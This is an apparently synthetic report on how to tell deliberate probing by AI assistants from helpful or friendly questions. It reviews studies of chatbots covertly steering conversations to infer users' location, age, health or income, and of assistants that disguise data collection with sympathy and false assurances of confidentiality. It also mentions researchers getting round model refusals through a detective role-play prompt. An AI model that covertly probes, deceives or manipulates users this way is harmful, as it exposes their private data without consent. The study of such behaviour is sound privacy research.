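# Telling deliberate probing by AI assistants from task-relevant and rapport-building questions

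## What is probing, and why does the wording of a question not settle it?

An AI assistant may ask a question because it needs a detail such as a date, a budget or a symptom before it can help, or it may ask about someone's weekend to keep a conversation friendly. It may also ask because the company that runs it wants to know something about the user. Asking for this last reason is probing, and it is hard to recognise because a probing question can be worded the same way as a helpful one.

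An AI assistant can ask "Who will be travelling with you?" to complete a task, to build rapport, or to probe. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book a hotel in Lisbon for four nights in June. The assistant needs to know who is travelling with her before it can choose a room, because one adult can take a single, while two adults and a baby need a double and a cot. If she has already booked and mentions to a chatbot that she is looking forward to the trip, the chatbot might ask the same question to make conversation, as a hairdresser would, but it doesn't need the answer. Now suppose she asks only what the weather in Lisbon is like in June. The assistant gives the temperatures and then asks who will be travelling with her, because the company behind it has instructed it to find out whether each user has a partner or children, information that advertisers pay for.

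If she replies "Just my son, he's six" each time, the transcripts will contain the same question and answer at that point. The wording of the question doesn't show why it was asked, whether the answer was needed, or where the answer will go. The purpose is to book a room in one case, to chat pleasantly in another, and to add to a customer profile in the third. The booking depends on her answer, but the weather report does not. Her answer then goes to a reservations desk, to nobody in particular, or to an advertiser.

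### Three kinds of question

A task-relevant question is one whose answer can improve the help the user asked for. Developers expect assistants to ask such questions. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, calls for Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but treats needless clarifying questions on simple tasks as a fault. A rapport-building question is meant to make the conversation friendly or supportive rather than to complete a task. Deliberate probing means asking questions to obtain personal information for a purpose other than the help or conversation the user came for.

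These definitions depend on a question's purpose, not its wording or topic, so one question can fit more than one of them. If the company in the weather example ran the hotel assistant instead and gave it the same instruction about partners and children, the question would be both task-relevant and deliberate probing.

Filtering an assistant's messages for words such as "married", "income" or "diagnosis" would be an unreliable way to detect probing. The filter would block "Are you married?" in a conversation about a tax return, where the answer may change the calculation. It would also allow "Who will be travelling with you?" in every conversation, even when the task doesn't require the answer.

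Rules about topics have a similar problem. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of assistants that remember earlier conversations, includes an instruction covering a long list of personal attributes, such as age, income, marital status and household composition. The assistant may not state or presuppose any of these, or ask the user to confirm them, unless the user raises the attribute first. This is a sensible way to stop an assistant from bringing up what it has stored, but read literally, the instruction does not cover the travel question, which is about a trip and does not mention a household.

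Tone is no better a guide. *Power of Words* (2025) describes a strategy in which a chatbot remarks that many people find it hard to disconnect from work, then asks about the user's occupation, so the question sounds like chat. Conversely, a participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people respond to manipulative design in assistants, became wary of intrusive questions after an assistant unexpectedly asked a personal question about their boss during a career chat. That question may well have been intrusive, but career advisers often have good reason to ask about a client's boss, and we can't tell from the question alone which case this was.

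### Disclosure and inference

An answer can reveal a personal attribute by disclosure or by inference. Disclosure happens when the user states the attribute, as "my son, he's six" states that the user has a child and gives the child's age. Inference happens when a person or a program works out an unstated attribute from other things the user said. A reader might guess from the same reply that the woman is a single parent, but her husband may just be working that week. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) gives a plainer example, in which a user who often brings academic material to an assistant may be a university teacher or a researcher, even if the user never mentioned a job. Because such guesses vary in quality, the study required the AI system to attach a confidence level to each attribute it inferred.

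A practical detail is also distinct from the private attribute behind it. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of how much a stranger could learn from an outgoing message, makes this distinction explicit. An AI model plays an adversary who sees only the message and must guess private facts about the writer. The model's instructions rule out guesses such as "needs transportation" or "wants a particular meal", because these are requests and the private attribute is whatever explains them. A special meal, for example, might point to a religion or an illness. By the same standard, "we'll need a cot" is a practical detail, and having a baby is the private attribute. The hotel needs to know about the cot, and it learns about the baby even if nobody there is curious.

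Small talk can be just as revealing. *AI and My Values* (2026) studies how an AI system can extract a person's values from casual conversation, which works only if the person shares personal information freely. So even when an answer reveals something intimate, we cannot tell from that alone what kind of question prompted it.

### Who can see the purpose

Four parties matter here. The user makes requests. The assistant answers them and may ask questions of its own. The operator is the company or person, such as a travel site, that deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions, called the system prompt. The developer trains the underlying model and limits what operators may do with it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) instead uses "developers" for people who build products on OpenAI's models, whom this report calls operators. One company can be both operator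 and developer, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models.

The user sees the conversation and often little else. Anthropic has Claude assume, unless the context indicates otherwise, that the user may be unable to see the operator's instructions and that the operator is not taking part live. The operator knows what it wrote in the system prompt and why, and may store the conversations and read them later. The assistant can see the system prompt and the user's messages, but may not know the reason for an instruction or what will happen to an answer. OpenAI acknowledges this about its own models, which can rely only on what they can observe in the current interaction and rarely have information about downstream use. Anthropic, as the developer, says it can see patterns across many interactions, but that is different from knowing what one travel site intends to do with one answer.

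An assistant can therefore probe on someone's behalf with no sign of it in its own instructions. For example, a travel site's system prompt might read "Always ask who is travelling, and save the answer." Anthropic tells Claude to follow restrictive or unusual instructions if a legitimate business reason is plausible, even when the operator gives none, and to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. The travel site's instruction easily meets that standard, but someone elsewhere in the company decides whether the saved answers go to hotels or to advertisers. Regardless of what the operator says, Anthropic also bars Claude from facilitating clearly illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection. Claude can apply that rule only to collection it is able to recognise.

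In other cases the system prompt states the purpose, but the user doesn't know it. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built assistants of this sort and ran a randomised trial in which each of 502 people chatted with either a probing assistant or a benign one. The benign assistants had a default prompt instructing the model to chat with users. The researchers gave the probing assistants a prompt to act as an investigator or detective building a profile, because the models declined when told directly to ask users for personal information.

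One of several probing prompts had the assistant ask openly for personal details at every turn. Another had it fulfil the user's request first and then ask for details, where a task-relevant follow-up would normally come. The most sociable version added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality, so its questions resembled rapport-building. The probing assistants collected significantly more personal information than the benign ones, and participants saw little more risk in the sociable version than in an ordinary chatbot.

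Zhan and colleagues compared whole assistants, so their trial does not measure how often a probing question and a helpful one have identical wording. It does show that an operator can turn a model anyone can download into a probing assistant with only a new system prompt and no further training.

A company can also find a new use for personal information after the conversation has ended. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of AI developers' privacy policies, notes that large platforms have said they intend, or reserve the right, to train AI models on data from their other products. A travel site could similarly decide to add family details from old bookings to a marketing database, even though the assistant had asked for them to find a room and its system prompt contained nothing suspicious.

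### The setting of a question

The setting may settle whether a question is proper when its wording does not. This idea underlies contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. On her account, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. Some norms concern what is appropriate to gather there, and others concern where the information may go next. They take account of the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a physician who may pass a patient's symptoms or family history to other doctors to aid a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. *Bit by Bit* (section *6.6.3 Privacy*)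 contrasts a doctor who shares health records with another doctor, which many people would not mind, with one who sells the same records to a marketing company.

Whether it is appropriate to gather information also depends on the role of the person asking and how they will use the answer. "Are you taking any medication?" is an ordinary question in a clinic because drugs interact, the patient expects to be asked, and confidentiality rules restrict how the answer may be shared. In a clothes shop, the question has no part in the sale, and a customer would reasonably wonder who wanted to know. A pharmacy is also a shop, but the question is appropriate there for much the same reasons as in the clinic.

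Contextual integrity is awkward to apply to general-purpose assistants because they do not belong to a single setting, such as a clinic or a shop. Within ten minutes, a user may ask about a rash, ask about running shoes, and complain about her sister, and each subject brings different expectations. *AI and My Values* observes that conversational agents increasingly blur the line between tool and companion, so it can be unclear which one the user thought she was talking to. The theory identifies the facts that matter, above all who receives the answer and on what terms, but it helps less where people have not yet settled the norms.

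### Three definitions, and what counts as a mistake

Deliberate probing describes what someone is doing, whereas calling probing illegitimate is a judgment that someone ought to flag or prevent it. Illegitimate probing has three candidate definitions. Under the intent definition, a question is illegitimate if the assistant asked it to obtain personal information for a purpose other than the help or conversation the user came for. Under the necessity definition, it is illegitimate if the assistant did not need the answer to give the help the user asked for. Under the outcome definition, it is illegitimate if the answer revealed a personal attribute, whatever the reason for asking.

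The intent and necessity definitions resemble two data protection principles that *User Privacy and Large Language Models* summarises. Purpose limitation, which allows an organisation to use data only for the purpose for which it collected them, resembles the intent definition, although it governs use rather than motive. Data minimisation, which allows an organisation to collect only the data necessary for a specific purpose, is close to the necessity definition. The outcome definition is closer to tests such as *InferPriv*, which measure what an adversary can work out, regardless of anyone's motives.

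How the travel question is classified depends on the definition. In the table, the reply to the question is "Just my son, he's six". The table also includes the case in which the hotel assistant's operator wants family details.

| Conversation | Intent | Necessity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | Legitimate | Legitimate | Illegitimate |
| Friendly small talk | Legitimate | Illegitimate on a strict reading, since the user asked for no help | Illegitimate |
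| Weather enquiry, operator wants family details | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
| Hotel booking, operator wants family details | Illegitimate | Legitimate | Illegitimate |

A detector is any program or person assigned to flag illegitimate questions. It makes a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags a legitimate question, and a false negative when it misses an illegitimate one. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly illegitimate. If 10 in every 1,000 conversations contain illegitimate probing, the base rate is 1 per cent.

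Each of these terms depends on how probing is defined. If a detector flags the plain hotel booking, that is a false alarm under the intent and necessity definitions but a correct detection under the outcome definition. The base rate also changes with the definition. If a travel site asks every customer "Who is coming?" and uses the answer only to find a room, the base rate is zero under the intent definition but could be close to 100 per cent under the outcome definition, because almost any honest answer reveals something about the customer's family or household.

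## Why do ordinary helpful questions reveal personal attributes?

Most practical needs have a personal cause that a listener can try to guess. Suppose a travel assistant planning a work trip asks a user what time he has to be home on Friday, and he answers "before sundown". The assistant needs a time to choose a train, but his answer also suggests that he is an observant Jew. A health assistant asks a woman with nausea when it is worst, and she says mostly in the mornings, for about three weeks now. Her answer helps to narrow down the cause, and it also raises the possibility that she is pregnant. A shopping assistant asks a man how much he can spend on a washing machine, and he says £150, in instalments if possible. The assistant can use this to choose which machines to show him, but it also suggests that he has a low income.

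None of these users stated the attribute, and each assistant asked only for something it could use. Some of the guesses are more reliable than others. Few people plan a Friday around sunset for non-religious reasons, but morning nausea has many causes, and the man with £150 may be a landlord furnishing a spare flat.

### From an answer to an attribute

The most direct route is entailment, where the answer would hardly make sense unless the person had the attribute. Drug names often work this way. A user who says she takes insulin almost certainly has diabetes. Other drugs are less specific. Doctors prescribe propranolol for high blood pressure, migraine and anxiety, so a user who mentions it probably has one of these conditions, but it isn't clear which. *InferPriv* lists phrases that led a model to guess a private attribute. Carrying insulin and a glucose monitor on a flight was a clue to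 type 1 diabetes, while a certified kosher meal and getting back before sundown on a Friday were each clues to Judaism.

Other answers only change the odds that a person has some attribute, through statistical correlation. The same list gives asking for an aisle seat and extra legroom as a clue to pregnancy, although tall people ask for them too. Another example is accepting a longer ride to save money, which it gives as a clue to low income. Models can also pick up correlations that people tend to miss. *When Ads Become Profiles*, a 2025 study, had language models guess facts about people from the advertisements those people saw online. A model named people's preferred political party correctly only 32 per cent of the time, but human guessers did worse, at 25 per cent.

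A person's wording and style can reveal personal attributes whatever the conversation is about. In April 2026 The Straits Times published a test in which journalists invented a user called Marcus and gave his questions to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. One question in the article contains a word used almost only in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, so a model could place the writer there from that word alone. This is hard to prevent, because even someone who declines to say where she grew up has to choose words to answer any other question. The journalists wrote Marcus's questions as well as his life story, so their test illustrates how wording can reveal an attribute but doesn't show how often this happens with real people.

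Details that reveal little separately can also reveal a lot together. A New York Times reporter, in a column that The Indian Express reprinted in July 2026, asked ChatGPT and Gemini what they had worked out about him. Over time he had mentioned a motorcycle, a car he repairs himself and a rusty patio table he wanted to repaint. Many people own one of these, but someone who works on all of them needs a garage, a driveway or a yard. Gemini concluded that he lived in a house in the Oakland hills rather than a flat downtown, having got the city from a question about flights. According to The Straits Times, the combination of zip code, birth date and gender is enough to identify nearly 90 per cent of Americans.

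Memory gives an assistant more details to combine. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user and brings them into later conversations. A chatbot deduced that the reporter had a long-term foot problem because he had asked about remedies for toe pain now and then over a year. No single question would have shown this. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory notes from ChatGPT users who had requested their own records under European data protection law and donated them. Only 28 per cent of the notes contained personal data as that law defines it, but 91 per cent of participants had some personal data in their notes. For the law's specially protected categories, which include health and religion, the figures were 7 per cent of notes and 54 per cent of participants. A system that seldom records anything sensitive can still hold something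 sensitive about most of its users. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the notes, and it agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time.

Inferences by any of these routes can be wrong. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators rejected 1,225 inferred attributes or marked them as uncertain. About a fifth of these relied on details that the conversation did not show or support. In another 16 per cent, the system had mistaken the subject of a task, fiction or the assistant's words for a fact about the user. Someone who asks for a story about a widow may be married, and someone who describes a rash may be asking about her son. A wrong guess can still matter to the user, because insurers and advertisers will act on it if they believe it.

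### How much does a question leak?

A question about step-free access plainly reveals more about a person's health than a question about window seats, and information theory offers a way to say how much more. The leak of a question is the expected drop in uncertainty about an attribute once the user has replied:

I(A;R|c) = H(A|c) − H(A|c,R)

A is the personal attribute, such as whether the user has a mobility impairment. R is the reply, which is unknown until the user gives it. The small c is the context, which is everything the observer already knows, including the conversation so far and any stored notes. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a fact the observer knows for certain has zero. For a yes-or-no attribute with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). H(A|c) is the uncertainty about the attribute before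 the reply, and H(A|c,R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, averaged over the possible replies. The difference, I(A;R|c), is the mutual information between attribute and reply.

The idea behind this measure is older than chatbots. *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012) models a "passive but curious" adversary and measures privacy loss as the adversary's gain in guessing private data after seeing what a user releases. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014) explains that the average gain equals the mutual information if the adversary assigns a probability to each possibility and is penalized logarithmically for giving the truth a low probability.

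Suppose a travel assistant asks 1,000 users whether they need step-free access, and 100 of them have a mobility impairment. Of those 100, 60 say yes. Of the other 900, 45 also say yes, perhaps because they have a pram or a heavy suitcase. A yes therefore raises the probability that a user has an impairment from 10 per cent to 60/105, or about 57 per cent. Of the 895 who say no, 40 have an impairment, so a no lowers the probability to about 4.5 per cent.

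| | Share of users | Probability of an impairment | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 100% | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| After a yes | 10.5% | 57% | 0.99 bits |
| After a no | 89.5% | 4.5% | 0.26 bits |

The average uncertainty after the reply is 0.105 × 0.99 + 0.895 × 0.26, or about 0.34 bits. Subtracting that from 0.47 gives a leak of about 0.13 bits.

That is negligible for most users, because nearly nine in ten say no and a no changes little. For those who say yes, the probability of an impairment rises almost sixfold, but they carry only a tenth of the weight in the average. Entropy also hides their exposure because the new probability, 57 per cent, is close to a coin toss. The observer is less certain about them after a yes than before it, so judged by entropy alone, they appear to have leaked a negative amount of information.

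Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, avoid this problem by scoring each answer separately. The score is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the answer multiplies the probability of any possible value of the secret. In the step-free example, a yes multiplies the probability of an impairment by 5.7, which is about 2.5 bits. A no multiplies the probability of having no impairment by only 1.06, which is less than 0.1 bits. Saeidian and colleagues also describe two ways of releasing data about a secret that get the same score on an older, averaged measure, even though one reveals the secret completely one time in six and the other never removes all doubt. They leave it to each system's designers to decide whether a rare but very revealing answer is acceptable, and suggest that an average may not be good enough in healthcare.

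How much a question leaks also depends on the context and the wording. If a user has already mentioned her wheelchair, H(A|c) is zero and the step-free question reveals nothing new about her mobility. Asking "Would you like a route with lifts?" instead may lead many more people without an impairment to say yes. If 30 per cent of them do, a yes raises the probability of an impairment to only about 18 per cent and the average leak falls to about 0.02 bits, while those who need a lift still get one. An operator would have to estimate these probabilities for its own users, so the formula is more useful for comparing questions than for scoring any one of them exactly.

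### Reddit comments and simulated conversations

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of how well language models make such inferences. It used 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, taken from forums where personal details were likely to come up. The researchers read the comments themselves and noted what they could tell about each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for up to three guesses per attribute.

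GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its three guesses did so 95.2 per cent of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate on sex (97.8 per cent) and place of birth (92.7 per cent), and reached 86.2 per cent on location and 78.3 per cent on age. They were least accurate on income (62.5 per cent), but there were only 40 cases. The researchers estimated that the models needed 1/100th of the money and 1/240th of the time that human readers did.

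These percentages measure how often the models matched what attentive human readers had concluded, and only where those readers felt fairly sure. The Reddit users never confirmed any of the answers. A user whose comments gave no hint of income has no income label and doesn't count as a failure. So the 85.5 per cent is not the chance that GPT-4 would be right about any given attribute of any given person.

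Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, which deleted places, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to about 55 per cent, still far higher than one would expect without the place names. The tool helped most where the writer had more or less stated the attribute. It did little for the most indirect clues, where accuracy fell only from 69 to 62 per cent. In one of the researchers' examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" at a junction. The comment contains no place name to delete, but GPT-4 works out that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

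A chatbot can also steer a conversation towards such clues. To test this, Staab and colleagues gave a GPT-4 chatbot the public task of being good company and the hidden task of finding out where the user lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 also played the users, based on 20 invented profiles, and was told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2 per cent of the time overall (60.3 for location, 49.6 for age and 67.9 for sex).

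One of the published conversations shows how hard the steering would be to spot. A simulated 61-year-old man in Auckland asks for tips on weeding. The chatbot advises him to water the soil first and adds that it isn't sure whether the weather is warm where he is. Weather matters to gardeners, so the remark reads as part of the advice. But in its hidden notes, the chatbot also says that knowing the season would help it work out which hemisphere he is in. He replies that it is winter, and the chatbot narrows his location to Australia or New Zealand. It later identifies Auckland correctly but guesses his age as 35, 40 or 45. In another conversation, it correctly places a 35-year-old physicist in Munich, but guesses that she is in her early twenties and leans towards thinking she is a man because she likes science.

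The researchers simulated the users because testing this on real people would have raised serious ethical concerns, but the simulation limits what the results can show. The same model wrote both sides, so the simulated users may have given the kind of hints that the chatbot was good at catching. The man from Auckland mentions the Waitakere Ranges, kauri trees and a haka within a few messages, which is more local detail than most people would supply. A coin toss would get sex right about half the time, so 67.9 per cent is a modest gain. Without an ordinary chatbot for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 59.2 per cent came from steering and how much the users would have revealed anyway. The later trial by Zhan and colleagues had both real participants and a benign chatbot.

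### Evidence from 2026

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and *InferPriv*, from October 2026, shows that current ones can infer personal attributes from very small clues. It tests messages that an assistant writes to other people on a user's behalf, such as a reply to a colleague who is booking hotel rooms, rather than users' answers to questions. The assistant has a file of notes about the user, three of which point to a sensitive attribute such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress. A second model then tries to guess that attribute from the message.

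The design removes two easy explanations for a correct guess. It counts only cases in which the assistant could do the job without acting on the sensitive notes, so the assistant had no need to hint at them. It also repeats each case without those notes and subtracts the guesses the second model still gets right, which might come from luck or from the rest of the file. The result measures leaks more closely than raw accuracy does, because it excludes guesses that an observer could have made beforehand.

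Five assistants took the test, each instructed not to overshare. GPT-6.1-Sol never named the attribute, but the second model's top guess still identified it in 21.0 per cent of cases. The rates were 14.6 per cent for Sonnet 5.5 and 13.0 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which named the attribute in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest rate, at 33.4 per cent. Without the privacy instruction, the rates ranged from 16.6 to 59.7 per cent. Letting GPT-6.1-Sol reason for longer did not help much. A case counted as a leak if any of five attempts at the message gave the attribute away, so the rate for a single message would be lower.

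A request for a low-sodium meal reads much the same whether an assistant or a user types it, so it is reasonable to expect users' own answers to contain similar clues. *InferPriv* can't show how often they do, because its assistants volunteered many of these requests, and a real user might reveal more or less.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model classified the users' messages, and about 21 per cent of the conversations contained personal health information. The most common kind was an age, gender or occupation that the user gave as background to a health question, which a helpful assistant might have asked for.

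Zaman and Hoque measured what people disclosed, not what a model could infer, and their classifier probably overcounted. They instructed it to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise, so a father asking about "a fever of 39" for his daughter could be counted as revealing his own health. Two people checked 200 of the results and accepted 94 per cent, but they applied the same rules.

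The same study looked at 7,051 notes in ChatGPT's memory, from 766 of the users. For 95 per cent of the notes, the researchers found no request to remember anything in the message just before. Dash and colleagues had found 96 per cent in their mostly European and American sample, using a similar search for words such as "remember". This is by design, since OpenAI's documentation tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. Saving can also change what a detail means. Zaman and Hoque describe passing complaints that became standing facts about the user, such as a note that someone has a persistent dry cough. If the user later asks about travel insurance, ChatGPT could then start from a health problem they have forgotten mentioning.

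The share of notes that concerned health is less clear. Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41 per cent of the notes, but they also score 82 per cent as "no risk", which on their scale means that the text contains no personal health data. The two figures can't both be right, and the true share may be nearer 18 per cent. The results also apply to an older version of the feature. By September 2026, OpenAI had made a summary the default in place of the list of saved notes.

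### Learning without probing

An assistant that isn't trying to learn about a user's private life will still learn about it. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that had no hidden task and simply responded supportively to someone having a hard time. For ethical reasons, they too simulated the users, drawing 240 profiles from a US national health survey. They told the model playing each user to treat personal information as private and to deflect questions that felt too sensitive. Another model then read each conversation and tried to recover 21 of the user's attributes.

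On average, the model attempted nine of the 21 attributes and got about seven right on its first guess. Overall, 76.5 per cent of its first guesses were correct. Someone who had never seen the conversation could have achieved some of that accuracy by guessing the most common answers. Psychological distress allows a fair comparison because the researchers chose equal numbers of users with low, moderate and serious distress. A blind guess would be right a third of the time, and the model was right 64.8 per cent of the time. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones.

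Simulating the users also distorted these results. The simulated users revealed about as many attributes as clients did in transcripts of real counselling sessions, but they revealed more about their mental health and less about ordinary facts. Their sex was apparent in 25 per cent of conversations, compared with 86 per cent of the real sessions. A real user would probably have told this chatbot less about her depression and more about her age, sex and education, without the chatbot trying to find out any of it.

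Some of this learning makes an assistant useful. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as central to personalisation as well as a privacy risk, and a user with diabetes may be glad of a restaurant suggestion that takes the condition into account. But because honest assistants also learn personal attributes, the fact that an assistant has learned one is poor evidence that it was probing. Suppose honest hotel assistants learn whether a guest has children in 80 per cent of bookings, and assistants built to find out learn it in 95 per cent. If one assistant in a hundred is built to find out, then discovering that an assistant knows whether a guest has children raises the probability that it was probing from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

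## Can users tell when an assistant is probing?

An assistant's questions may reveal that it is probing, even when what it knows about a user doesn't. In the two main experiments on whether users notice, people often noticed personal questions that were blunt, badly timed or off the subject. They seldom objected to friendly questions that fitted the conversation, even when the assistant asked them in order to build a profile of the user.

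Neither experiment directly tested whether people can tell when an assistant is probing. A direct test would give some people a probing assistant and others an honest one that asks just as many questions, then have everyone guess which they had used. If 60 out of 100 people in each group said their assistant was probing, they couldn't tell the difference. Zhan and colleagues included honest assistants, but these asked few questions, and nobody had to guess. *Power of Words* had no honest assistant. Both studies relied on ratings, comments and behaviour, which are indirect evidence.

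### Four ways of asking

Zhan and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research. Of the 600 who finished, the researchers excluded 98 who had failed attention checks, barely chatted or given the same rating to everything. The remaining 502 each had one conversation, on any topic, with one of twelve assistants. Each assistant combined one of four system prompts with one of three models: a small version of Llama 3, a large version of Llama 3, or the small Mistral 7B. About 125 people talked to an assistant with each prompt.

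Besides the benign prompt, the study used a direct one (ask openly), a user-benefit one (help first) and a reciprocal one (help first, with sympathy and stories). Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. The researchers explained its real purpose afterwards and let anyone withdraw.

The researchers counted disclosures with a program called NuExtract, which searched each conversation for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. One of them also coded 60 conversations by hand and agreed closely with the program (kappa = 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After chatting, participants rated how risky and trustworthy the assistant seemed, whether it had asked for too much, and whether its questions were relevant and justified. They also reported whether they had given false or incomplete answers.

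The researchers checked some of these reports against the age, gender and other details that Prolific held. They could check 41 of 70 people who admitted giving false information, and 40 of those had done so. They could also check 20 of 70 people who said they had been truthful, and 17 of those had given matching details. The table shows which assistants the 40 people confirmed to have given false information had used.

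| Assistant | Personal information collected | Confirmed cases of false information | Discomfort with the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close to none in most conversations | 3 | Not reported |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 | 33.6% of conversations |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 17 | 19% of conversations |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, less than the other two | 4 | None reported |

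The direct and user-benefit assistants collected significantly more personal information than the reciprocal ones. Zhan and colleagues call the social strategies the most effective in their abstract, which readers could easily misread as a claim about the amount collected. The reciprocal assistants stood out because they collected much more than the benign ones without arousing much suspicion.

The direct and user-benefit assistants' lead may also be smaller than it looks, because the count includes answers whether or not they were true. One participant told a user-benefit assistant to call them "Knight" for now, and another gave a direct assistant a name but said it was fictitious. Nobody has recalculated the totals using only truthful answers.

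Participants felt that the direct and user-benefit assistants asked for too much, and that their questions were less relevant and less justified than those of the reciprocal and benign assistants. The reciprocal assistants did not differ significantly from the benign ones on relevance, justification, trust or how often people reported giving false information. Yet the reciprocal assistants requested personal information about as often as the direct and user-benefit ones, whereas in 84.9 per cent of their conversations the benign assistants rarely did so.

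That doesn't prove the two sets of ratings were the same. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed a small one. The comparison is also weak evidence of how people would rate an honest travel or health assistant, which has to ask many questions to do its job. A few people did react badly to the reciprocal version. Some found its stories about other people inauthentic, and one objected that an AI had no need for the information.

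### Chatting compared with filling in a form

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 other people an optional form, supposedly to personalise a chat that would follow. Only 12 of them (24 per cent) entered anything. On the large Llama model, 39 out of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit assistant, and 40 out of 43 did so to the reciprocal one. The claim that over 90 per cent of people disclosed personal information to the probing assistants is based on only these two of the nine, which the researchers chose because they had collected the most.

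The form group was also a separate group of recruits, so the comparison isn't part of the randomised trial. The form stated that answering was optional and had a button for continuing without answering. A question in a chat has no such button, so the user has to ignore it or think of a polite way to refuse. The gap between 24 and over 90 per cent could come from the conversation, the missing button or both. It doesn't show that people failed to notice the questions in the chat.

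People can also notice that an assistant is asking for a lot and still answer. On average, participants responded to 84 per cent of the explicit personal questions from that user-benefit assistant, although people generally rated user-benefit assistants as asking for too much. Three people completed every field of the form, and all three gave false information. Counting refusals would miss people like them, who may be wary but invent answers instead of declining.

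### When the assistant hides its purpose

*Power of Words* did more to keep its assistants from arousing suspicion. The researchers recruited 84 people in China, mostly university students, through posters in WeChat groups. Each had nine conversations about study, work and everyday life. For some participants, the assistant sought one kind of personal information, such as finances or health, while for others it sought any kind. Most versions of the assistant used persuasion strategies, and the most advanced one chose a strategy based on how willing the user seemed to share information. All of them also had a step for rewriting replies that might seem intrusive.

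Without any of the persuasion strategies, 54.8 per cent of conversations in the first group still contained some personal information. The comparison assistant in these conversations had the same hidden goal and the same rewriting step, so the figure measures how often people disclosed something to an assistant that was trying to hide its probing, not to an ordinary chatbot.

People might have said much of this to an ordinary chatbot too. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to label 1.24 million messages sent to chatbots and found personal information in 34.5 per cent of them. The conversations in *Power of Words* averaged more than five turns, and an ordinary conversation of that length could easily contain something personal. The benign assistants in the trial by Zhan and colleagues collected almost nothing, but someone paid to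 try out a chatbot may have less reason to talk about their life than someone with a real problem.

With the strategies, the share of conversations containing any personal information rose to 97.3 per cent. The 205.4 per cent increase in the researchers' abstract is for a narrower measure, how often the assistant obtained at least one item of the kind it was trying to get. This roughly tripled, from 20.2 to 61.7 per cent of conversations. But the researchers also give 32.7 per cent as the comparison figure for targeted success. Against that figure, their best strategy, at 73.3 per cent, was an increase of 124.2 per cent. The six strategies they list average about 57 per cent, which would be an increase of about 75 per cent.

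The groups were also small. Seven versions of the assistant and two kinds of goal make 14 groups, with six people in each if the researchers divided them equally. Nine conversations with one talkative student provide less evidence than one conversation with each of nine people. The study is good evidence that a disguised assistant can get people to disclose more, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

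The study used three models, GPT-4o and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen, to assess the user and choose the strategy. The choice of model made no significant difference to the results, and the researchers take this as a sign that a small model would be enough. But GPT-4o wrote every reply that participants saw, so the study can't show whether a small model could keep up the same conversation by itself.

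The researchers conclude that users failed to detect the manipulation, but they don't report asking anyone whether they had suspected a hidden purpose. Their questionnaires asked about things such as usability, trust, effort and frustration. When the assistant sought any personal information, people rated the adaptive version as more usable, trustworthy and satisfying than the comparison assistant. When it sought a single kind of information, the researchers write that the versions differed significantly on every rating, but their table shows no significant difference for trust or satisfaction. These ratings compare one probing assistant with another. They suggest that persuasion needn't make a probing assistant less pleasant to use, but they can't show that people find it as trustworthy as an honest one.

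The participants' comments are more informative. One believed the chatbot was asking for more information to help better with the task. Many others praised its guidance as useful and competent. Another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. That person may well have had doubts and answered anyway.

### Why people miss it

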